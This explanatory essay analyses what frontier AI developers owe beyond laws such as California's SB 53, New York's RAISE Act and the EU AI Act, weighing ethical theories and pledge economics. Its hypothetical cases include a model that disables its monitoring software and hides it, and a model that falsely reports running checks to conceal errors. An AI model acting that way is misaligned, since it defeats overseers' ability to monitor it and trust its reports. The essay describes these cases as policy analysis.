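# What frontier AI developers owe beyond legal compliance, and whether their voluntary safety pledges hold

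## What the law requires of frontier AI developers and where it is silent

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and a few American states have imposed duties on these companies, mostly to publish and report information. Much of what the companies do about danger still depends on their own judgment and public promises.

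Suppose a developer is a month away from releasing a model. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it and hides having done so. Nobody has been harmed. The company could postpone the release and retrain the model, release on schedule with closer monitoring, or release on schedule and mention the finding deep in a long technical document. No American AI statute directly requires it to choose one of these options over the others. The law also leaves largely open what the company owes the public then, and whether anyone can rely on its earlier promises.

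The model in this example has a fault of alignment, the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend. The fault also poses a catastrophic risk if it could lead to mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems. Large developers usually have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They usually release a new model with a system card, which reports the model's tests and known risks. Both practices began as voluntary commitments, or pledges, which are public promises that no statute obliged a company to make. Conduct goes beyond compliance when it reduces harm more than any law in force requires. A company's conduct can differ from its pledges, because it may break a promise or take precautions it never promised.

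### The law as it stands in December 2026

The main American statute is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It uses its own, narrower definitions, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's public database of AI laws. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and anyone who has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

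The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

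A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capability, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased models. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card can serve as that report. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

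The requirements are lighter for smaller frontier developers, whose transparency reports need only basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Frontier developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

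Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident violates the statute but does not face this fine.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern but does not yet bind any developer. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. The heaviest duties again fall on large developers, who must publish frameworks and follow them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators adopted California's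 definition of the models covered. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's law still differs from California's in two ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement, while California allows 15 days. It also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could add detail that the legislature left out. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law built, like the other two, around transparency,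 safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further than any of these. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that status for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate is direct, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe its own approach to mitigation and then follow it.

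In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that spells out how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to fine model developers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

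The United States has no federal statute of this kind, though Congress has considered bills. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the federal government has "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but California's SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, so a future act of Congress could replace California's duties with weaker or stronger ones.

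### What these laws leave to the company

This law has three kinds of gap, which affect how well outsiders can judge a company. Where there is no rule, they may never learn what the company decided. Where a rule requires the company only to disclose what it has found, they can at least see its decision and criticise it. Where a rule exists but its definitions leave out the case at hand, they may wrongly believe that the law has dealt with it.

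No statute sets how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but it gives no probability at which a company must stop. A company can comply whether it tolerates a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of such a harm, as long as it describes how it set its threshold. The European code comes closer to a limit, because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for that judgment themselves but must justify them.

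These laws also set no minimum for safety research, safety staff or the computing power a company gives to either. The public learns about safety spending mostly from companies that choose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well its staff oversee AI agents.

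In the United States, developers can largely decide for themselves whether to train or release a model, provided they make the required disclosures. SB 53 requires no licence or prior approval. A company may publish its risk summary on the day of release, so the public may not learn of a danger until the model is available. Publication may still change what companies do, because a developer that expects customers, reporters and the Attorney General to read its assessment has a reason to fix what looks bad in it, and the ban on misleading statements makes problems harder to hide. But a company that publishes an accurate and alarming summary has met its duty to disclose, and can then release the model unless it has promised not to in its own framework. In Europe, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market.

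In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state go beyond disclosure by setting baseline safety standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also recommended giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these recommendations is law, and companies now make these decisions themselves.

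SB 53 covers only some of the misalignment that a company finds before release. Deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident only if the model used it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and thereby demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company in the opening example found the problem in its own tests, and if it designed those tests to provoke deception, it has no incident to report. This exception is reasonable, because a duty to report every provoked failure would place the greatest burden on the companies that test most. If the model had done the same thing during ordinary work and the risk had been grave enough, the company would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The statute does not require the company to retrain the model in either case. The theft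 of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Several of these gaps affect models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer sends its periodic summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to it, and the summary is exempt from the state's public records law. In Europe, the Act's duties apply to models on the market. Its recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

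A developer's unreleased models can be more capable than any it has released. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures for three unreleased models, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarized in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On Anthropic's own capability index, the internal model of November 2026 scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. Anthropic was already using the stronger model for its own work, which the public learned because the company chose to disclose it.

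Legislators left developers much of this discretion on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. The statute therefore relies on companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. AEI's report likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Governor Newsom criticized Washington for leaving regulation to the companies, which he called "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". His criticism applies in a milder form to SB 53, because it lets companies choose their own thresholds. The legislature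 acknowledged as much in its findings, which say that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". General law, especially negligence, still applies, but SB 53 itself relies on developers to take more care than it requires.

### When the definition misses the model

The threshold of 10^26 operations can miss highly capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI development. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance marks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress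 in algorithms, which lets a developer get more capability from the same amount of computation.

Whether most of these models fall outside SB 53 depends on which training operations are counted. Developers first pretrain a model on a large amount of text, which is usually the largest stage of training. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that needed 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold of 10^26. If the developer later applies another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

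Anthropic's figure appears to cover all training. If it covered only pretraining, it would prove little about whether the statute applies. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification from X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The clarification linked to the account of Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. If so, the company's count and the statute's count are close enough to compare, and most of the Claude models of 2026 were not frontier models under Californian law.

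Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and the statement was only about "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that this wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations in training, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If any of them did, Anthropic has to publish a framework and a transparency report for those models. Neither duty extends to its models below the threshold, for which the statute "encourages" incident reports without requiring them. The whistleblower protections are broader, since that part of the law refers to foundation models in general and sets no compute minimum. A system card for a model below the threshold is still voluntary in California, as every system card was before 2026.

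A company that never crossed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would owe nothing under the law, whatever its models could do. Kaplan considers this realistic. According to 机器之心, the article argues that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above that threshold, even if it put no limit on the speed of its internal research. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be well above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The EU also counts more kinds of computation, because the AI Act's recitals include computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention.

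Legislators had reason to use computation as the test, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology is to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Computation is hard for outsiders to verify, so they depend largely on the developer's word for whether a model is above the threshold. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure.

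An earlier draft of SB 53 would have been easier to adapt because it let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (copy at California Compute, 2025), legislators removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold to meet opponents' concerns, and at the same time dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The Department of Technology can now only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to enact. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

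Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a low threshold could burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days after his objection, Anthropic disclosed that most of its own models were at less than a tenth of his estimate. The concern about cost does not depend on that estimate, but SB 53 already exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties, and a lower compute threshold could keep the same exemption.

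## Why a developer may owe more than the law demands

Economists, philosophers and the United Nations have offered several reasons why a company might owe the public more care than the law requires, though the legislators who wrote SB 53 did not. Most of these reasons predate large AI models. On some of these views, a company owes its customers honesty and little else, while on others it may have to hold back a finished product to protect people it has never dealt with.

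A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A developer has finished a model that writes software and does office work. In internal tests, the model makes a mistake and hides it in about two of every thousand tasks, for example by reporting that a program passed a check that the model never ran. The likely customers include hospitals and electricity companies. The developer's own engineers already use the model to write code, including some that protects its weights from theft. Retraining would take two months and would probably remove the fault. No law forbids the release, and the nearest rival is three months behind.

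The developer could test the model further, disclose the finding to customers, or warn people who depend on the model's work without having chosen it, such as patients at a hospital that uses it. It could also strengthen its security, delay the release, or ask lawmakers for a rule that binds every developer.

### Friedman's case for law and honest dealing

The best-known argument for a narrow view of what companies owe is economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). It starts from the premise that only people can have responsibilities. A corporate executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can within the rules of society. An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is therefore spending other people's money. It is the owners' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise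 and the employees' if wages fall. Friedman compared this to a tax that the executive imposes and spends without having been elected to do either. He also doubted that executives know how to solve social problems, and he expected owners to dismiss those who tried.

Friedman's argument allows managers to pursue goals other than profit when the owners want them to. The manager of a charitable hospital serves the hospital's purpose, and a sole proprietor may spend their own money on any cause. If investors buy shares in an AI company whose charter puts safety alongside profit, its managers can spend money on safety and still be acting faithfully for the owners. Friedman also did not object to precautions that pay for themselves through goodwill or easier hiring, though he admired owners who refused to present such spending as public service.

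Friedman set limits on the pursuit of profit. Managers must follow the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and must compete "without deception or fraud". By "ethical custom" he probably meant the expectations that people in business already share, such as telling the truth and keeping one's word. A broader reading could concede nearly everything to his opponents. Boise State University's *Part 4*, a chapter on duties and stakeholder theory, points out that once companies must be ethical as well as law-abiding, much of the dispute comes down to what ethics requires. But Friedman cannot have meant the phrase so broadly, because extra spending on pollution control was one of his examples of what managers should not do.

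Even on that reading, new customs can form. If most frontier developers publish their test results and customers come to expect it, a developer that keeps its results secret departs from custom even where no statute applies. But a young industry has few settled customs, and its largest companies do much to shape them.

On Friedman's view, the developer in the example may not tell hospitals that the model reports its errors reliably. Saying nothing would also be hard to defend, because a hospital that buys an agent which reports on its own work will assume the reports are honest. A seller who knows otherwise and keeps quiet comes close to deceiving the hospital. The developer may delay the release if a scandal would cost it more than two months of sales, but it owes patients no precautions beyond those the law, including the law of negligence, already requires.

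The comparison with a tax is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the money belonged to the owners. A factory that saves $10 million by dumping waste in a river has moved part of its costs onto the people downstream. A manager who refuses to dump the waste has not taxed the owners, since they had no claim to that saving. Hiring a manager does not give them one, because an agent may not do for them what they may not do themselves. Friedman would answer that people disagree about how much pollution is too much and that legislatures exist to settle this. His answer is strongest when a legislature has considered a danger and chosen a rule, but in the example only the developer knows about the danger.

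### Harms that prices leave out

Friedman's defence of profit relies on markets in which people take part only if they gain. In his 1973 essay *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed to two cases in which this protection fails. Some companies do not pay for the harm they cause, as with pollution, and some know more about a product than its buyers do. Both problems arise in the example. A concealed error could harm patients, who are not party to the sale, and the developer knows how often the model hides its mistakes while the hospital does not.

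Arrow thought that ethics could repair some of this damage. In *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969), he interpreted social norms as a way societies compensate for market failures, and in *Information and Economic Behavior* (1973), he argued that ethical codes can help preserve markets. The market for AI agents could need such help. If hospitals cannot tell an honest agent from a deceptive one, they will pay less for both, and a developer that spent two months on retraining will not recover the cost. Cato and Lutz (2018) pieced together Arrow's scattered writing on ethics in *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies* and found that he also expected public policy and social norms to influence each other.

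A norm of candour would be useful for these reasons, but they do not yet show that one company must be candid when others are not, since candour from only one company fixes very little.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets companies drive down rivals' sales and bargain without concern for the other side because competition moves markets toward Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A company that profits from a market failure is therefore using the freedoms of competition while undermining the reason for them. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up the resulting duty in a motto: "Do not exploit market failures."

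Heath concluded from this principle that companies should minimise the harms they impose on third parties, reduce the gap between what they know and what customers know, and compete only through price and quality. Ideal regulation would enforce these rules, but he called the law "a somewhat blunt instrument", because regulators lack information and enforcement is expensive. Where a good rule is missing for these reasons, he thought a company should act as though it existed. Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach*, call these duties "beyond-compliance norms", though they dispute the foundation Heath gave them.

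An ideal rule would surely require the seller of an AI agent to reveal how often the agent hides mistakes, so Heath's approach directly supports disclosure. It also supports testing and security, because undiscovered faults and stolen models harm people outside the sale. A rival's progress would not cancel these duties in Heath's view, though he accepted that competitive pressure can sometimes excuse a breach. He also holds that companies should not oppose regulation that corrects market failures or seek protection from competitors. A developer that asks for a licensing rule that only it can afford to meet would be exploiting its position while claiming to do its duty.

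Critics doubt that companies could follow Heath's approach. Endörfer and Larue describe a factory whose river pollution harms its own customers. Some pollution may be efficient because it makes the product cheaper, but to find the right amount, the factory would have to know how each customer values clean water against a lower price. Only a perfect market would reveal that information, and the duty exists because the market is imperfect. If Heath instead required only that deals benefit both sides, he would ask too little, because even a buyer who overpays a monopolist is better off than without the goods.

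Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects more broadly that rules derived from perfect competition do not carry over to real markets. A related result in economics, the theory of the second best, holds that when one condition of a perfect market fails, meeting the remaining conditions may not improve the outcome. For instance, if every other developer hides its model's faults, a developer that reveals its own could lose customers to worse products.

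Endörfer and Larue propose a more modest duty, under which companies may not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. This suits the example better than the full theory because the developer does not know the efficient rate of concealed errors and does not need to. It can foresee that a hidden mistake in software for hospital prescriptions could injure someone, while one in advertising copy almost certainly would not. So it could release the model for low-risk work and keep it out of hospitals until the retraining is done.

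### Stakeholders and human rights

Stakeholder theory extends a company's obligations to outsiders without relying on an argument about efficiency. In *Strategic Management* (1984), the management scholar R. Edward Freeman defined stakeholders as those who can affect, or are affected by, a company's pursuit of its aims. The theory holds that managers should take account of all these people, not only the owners. For the developer, they include its engineers and investors, the hospital, and the hospital's patients, even though the patients have neither paid the developer nor signed a contract with it.

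Stakeholder theory runs into difficulty when these groups' interests conflict. Patients would gain from a delay, while investors and some customers would lose. Brennan, in a review of Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, calls stakeholder theory and its stockholder rival either false or empty, depending on the interpretation. The dilemma might arise for stakeholder theory because a rule that gives everyone's interests equal weight would have a company treat its own workers like strangers, which few people accept, while a rule that managers must "consider" everyone forbids almost nothing. The theory gives the developer a good reason to find out who could be hurt, but little help in deciding whether to release.

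Human rights offer a firmer standard because they protect some interests that a company may not trade away for profit. The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. Principle 11, reproduced with its commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11*, states that businesses should avoid infringing on human rights and should address harms in which they are involved. According to the commentary, this responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations protecting human rights", whether or not a government meets its own obligations. UNGP Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* adds that companies should follow the international standard where national law is weaker and, where the two conflict, should look for ways to honour that standard within the law.

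Other principles set out a process the UN calls human rights due diligence. A company assesses how its activities could affect people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and communicates them. The developer would have to ask what a concealed error could do in a hospital or a power grid, where people's lives and health are at stake. If no lesser step, such as excluding those customers, could prevent serious harm, it would have to delay.

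A body of governments endorsed the Guiding Principles, which gives them more authority than a company's own code, but they are not a treaty and no court enforces them directly. They also cover only human rights. A concealed error that costs a retailer $2 million may seriously wrong the retailer without infringing anyone's human rights. It can also be hard to say when a small risk of harm infringes a right. A company that sells a product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a user has not obviously violated that user's right to life.

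### Imposing risk without consent

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson addresses that problem of small probabilities in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He begins with the presumption that each person has a right not to be exposed by others to risks to their health or property, then tries to determine when that right can be overridden.

Hansson shows that requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would bring ordinary life to a halt, because any resident could forbid a neighbour to drive through town or heat a house with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Professional risk analysts use a more permissive test, under which a risk is acceptable if its total benefits exceed its total expected harm, no matter who benefits or who is harmed. Hansson objects that this test lets a company endanger one person for another's gain.

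Hansson illustrates the objection with a gas leak at a chemical factory. Managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over a neighbourhood of 10,000 people, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so a simple calculation favours sending him. Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one individual. But the fairer choice leads to about nine more expected deaths.

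Hansson's own rule, which he calls preliminary, is that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. If people could impose only those risks that benefit the person exposed, traffic would stop, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Traffic becomes acceptable if everyone may drive and everyone bears the risk, but this doesn't cover someone who lives beside a factory, never uses its product, and uses goods from other factories that endanger other people. Hansson therefore considers the whole system of risks and benefits that people exchange. He requires the system to be equitable because it could benefit everyone and still be unfair, if one class did the dangerous work and received almost none of the advantages.

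Suppose that releasing now instead of in two months would bring the company and its customers $300 million in benefits and cause $50 million in expected harm, mostly to patients. Ordinary risk analysis would favour releasing now, because the net benefit is $250 million. Under Hansson's rule, that net benefit would not justify exposing the patients unless the developer could also show that they receive a fair share of the gain, perhaps through better or cheaper care.

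Expected values are an even weaker guide to catastrophic risk. Hansson accepts them for frequent accidents such as car crashes, where good and bad outcomes average out over thousands of cases. No number of other good decisions could offset a nuclear war, and the same is true of an AI system that causes mass casualties.

No single company can make a society's exchange of risks equitable, so Hansson's rule is easier to apply to a legislature than to a firm. But a company can usually tell when it is adding a danger for people who gain little from it, and it can reduce that danger or warn them.

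### What a promise adds

The grounds so far apply even if the company has never spoken about safety. A promise creates a further duty. Suppose the developer had announced a year earlier that it would not release any model that hides errors from users until it had fixed the fault. It would then have a reason to take the two months even if every other argument permitted release. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), traced this duty to the assurance a promise gives. Someone who deliberately leads people to count on an action must normally perform it unless those people agree otherwise.

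This account fits public pledges less well than private promises. A friend who is owed a favour can waive it, but nobody can waive a pledge on behalf of the public. It may also be unclear who was relying on the pledge. The duty is easier to establish when particular people have acted on the pledge, such as a hospital that signed a contract, an engineer who turned down another job, or a legislator who delayed a bill because the companies seemed to be dealing with the problem.

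Whether a company has kept faith also depends on how it worded its pledge and when it changed its mind. "We will not release" commits a company to a result, whereas "we aim to" commits it only to an effort. A company that reserves the right to revise its policy, and revises it openly before testing a model, has kept more faith than one that revises it after seeing a bad result. Friedman's ban on deception covers companies that never meant to keep their word. A company that was sincere at first and later broke its pledge for profit has not necessarily deceived anyone, but it has broken a promise, which ethical custom in business also condemns.

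A company can avoid a duty that rests only on a promise by not making the promise. If critics attack only broken pledges, they give cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making any. Promises therefore work better as an addition to the other grounds for duty than as a replacement for them.

### Filling gaps that governments leave

Some management scholars go further and give companies a political role. Scherer and Palazzo (2011), in *The new political role of business in a globalized world*, reject the traditional division of labour in which firms pursue profits and states provide public goods, arguing that globalisation has broken it down. Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016), in *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, trace the idea to the years after the fall of the Berlin Wall, when multinational companies expanded across borders but democratic institutions did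 not. They define political corporate responsibility as responsible business activity that provides public goods where public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to do so.

A public good in this sense is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published method for detecting concealed errors is an example, because every other company can use it, including the rival three months behind. This argument therefore supports sharing tests and helping to write common rules, which the other theories mostly treat as optional. It gives less support to a delay, which may protect patients but gives other companies nothing they can use.

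The theory describes what companies do better than it proves that they must do it. A government's failure to provide something does not by itself make a company responsible for providing it. It can also be hard to tell whether a government overlooked something or decided against it. California's legislators, for example, decided against an audit requirement when they dropped it from SB 53. A developer that commissions an audit anyway does no harm to democracy, but it can hardly claim to be filling a gap that the legislature overlooked.

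In *Who Fills the Global Governance Gap?*, Eberlein questions the assumption that companies take on public tasks only as governments give them up. Companies and governments may instead work on a problem together. For example, a developer could share its test method with a regulator, which could then require every developer to use it.

### Which grounds support which duties

The table applies each ground to the developer with the error-concealing model.

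| Ground | Test further | Disclose to customers | Warn outsiders | Strengthen security | Delay release | Seek regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dealing (Friedman) | If it pays | Yes, enough to avoid deception | No | If it pays | If it pays | No |
| Market failure (Arrow, Heath) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If serious harm is foreseeable | No, but do not obstruct it |
| Stakeholders (Freeman) | Yes | Yes | Yes | A reason to | A reason to | Unclear |
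| Human rights (UN Principle 11) | Yes | Yes | If their rights are at risk | If rights are at risk | If nothing less prevents serious harm | No |
| Imposed risk (Hansson) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If outsiders bear an unfair risk | Perhaps, to make the system fair |
| Promises | If promised | If promised | If promised | If promised | If promised | If promised |
| Political responsibility (Scherer and Palazzo) | Yes, and share the methods | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Weak support | Yes |

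Disclosure to customers has the broadest support. Even someone who accepts only Friedman's limits should conclude that the developer must tell hospitals about the fault, and the other general theories reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Disclosure is also cheap compared with the other options. But it does not protect everyone, because a hospital that knows about the fault may still buy the model, and its patients have no say.

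A duty to delay also requires that the developer foresee serious harm it cannot prevent by a narrower step, or that it has promised to wait. In this case, the two months of retraining fit within the three-month lead, so the developer would lose sales but keep first place. A six-month delay would be harder to justify by its outcomes, because hospitals might by then have bought a rival's model with the same fault. But that possibility would not release the developer from an unconditional promise to wait.

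The case for seeking regulation is the weakest. Friedman would leave the decision to the political process, in which managers may take part as citizens. Heath worried about companies that use rules to keep out competitors. Only political corporate responsibility clearly supports seeking regulation, although anyone who thinks outsiders deserve a say in the risks they bear has a reason to want it.

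### Three objections to duties beyond the law

A modern counterpart to Friedman's argument about taxes is that an AI company has no democratic standing to decide how much risk is acceptable. Friedman anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation. He thought people who argue this way have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way without one.

A developer that holds back its own model does not overrule voters, because the law permits the release without requiring it. The objection would be decisive if the developer forced its caution on others, for instance by sabotaging a rival's model. Releasing the model is also an unelected company's decision about how much risk other people should bear. The objection does show that a company's board cannot make a risk to outsiders legitimate merely by approving it. Anyone who takes democratic standing seriously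 should therefore want the developer to disclose the risk, since voters and legislators cannot make decisions about a risk they have never heard of.

Another objection is that nobody knows the probability that a concealed error in this model will kill someone, and a duty based on invented numbers would be arbitrary. Hansson replies that people almost never know exact probabilities outside games of chance, yet they still have to act responsibly. In his example, someone who has checked a revolver and concluded that it is empty can reasonably say they know it is unloaded, and just as reasonably refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger. Their evidence is the same, but a mistake would be fatal if someone pulled the trigger.

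Scientists normally require strong proof before they accept a claim, which protects them from chasing false leads. Hansson argues that demanding the same proof before acting on early signs of danger would be irrational and hard to defend morally. He still wants scientists to judge those signs carefully, so that a misread result does not lead to needless precautions.

Uncertainty about a risk is a weaker reason to skip a cheap precaution than an expensive one. Suppose a serious failure would cause $10 billion in damage, and either a two-month delay costing $100 million or a further round of tests costing $1 million would prevent it. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of failure is above 1%, and the tests are worth theirs if it is above 0.01%. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, they will disagree about the delay, but even the most optimistic should support the tests. This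 calculation ignores who bears the harm, which Hansson would count as a further reason for caution.

Waiting for harm to appear may not show whether a product is safe. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes about five extra cases, but researchers studying that group could not distinguish the increase from chance. Similarly, a model that hides its mistakes could slightly increase the number of failures in software that already fails occasionally. A clean record after release would then be weak evidence that the model is safe.

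The last objection is that protecting the public is the government's job. Governments can tax, inspect and punish, and they answer to voters, so they have the better claim to set limits on risk for everyone. The commentary on Principle 11 accepts that states have these obligations and says a company's responsibility does not diminish them. Both duties can apply at once, just as a driver must take care even on a road that the police patrol.

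A government also cannot take over some duties until the company has acted. In the example, only the developer knows that the model hides its errors, and no regulator can set a limit on a fault that nobody has reported. Once the developer has disclosed the finding and a legislature has had a fair chance to respond, the objection becomes stronger, especially against asking one company to bear costs its competitors avoid. It remains weak against the duty to test, because the developer has access to the model months before anyone else.

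## How voluntary pledges fared in chemicals, nuclear power and climate policy

Companies in other hazardous industries made voluntary pledges long before AI developers did, and researchers have had time to study the results. American chemical companies promised to cut pollution and accidents, nuclear operators agreed to inspect one another's plants, and more than a thousand companies set targets for their greenhouse gas emissions. The results depended partly on whether anyone could detect a breach and penalize the company for it.

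### When a costly promise is worth keeping

Suppose a company cares only about money and has promised a precaution that costs $100 million. If it breaks the promise and the public finds out, it will lose $500 million through lost customers, lawsuits and tighter regulation. It will keep the promise only if

cost of keeping it < chance of detection × loss if caught.

With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is $50 million, so the company breaks its promise. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is $150 million, so the company keeps it. At 20%, the expected loss is $100 million, which equals the gain from cheating. The economist Gary Becker used the same reasoning in 1968 to analyse when crime benefits the offender.

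Detection does not always lead to a loss. If outsiders discover the breach 30% of the time but customers and regulators react in only half of those cases, the expected loss falls to $75 million and cheating becomes profitable again.

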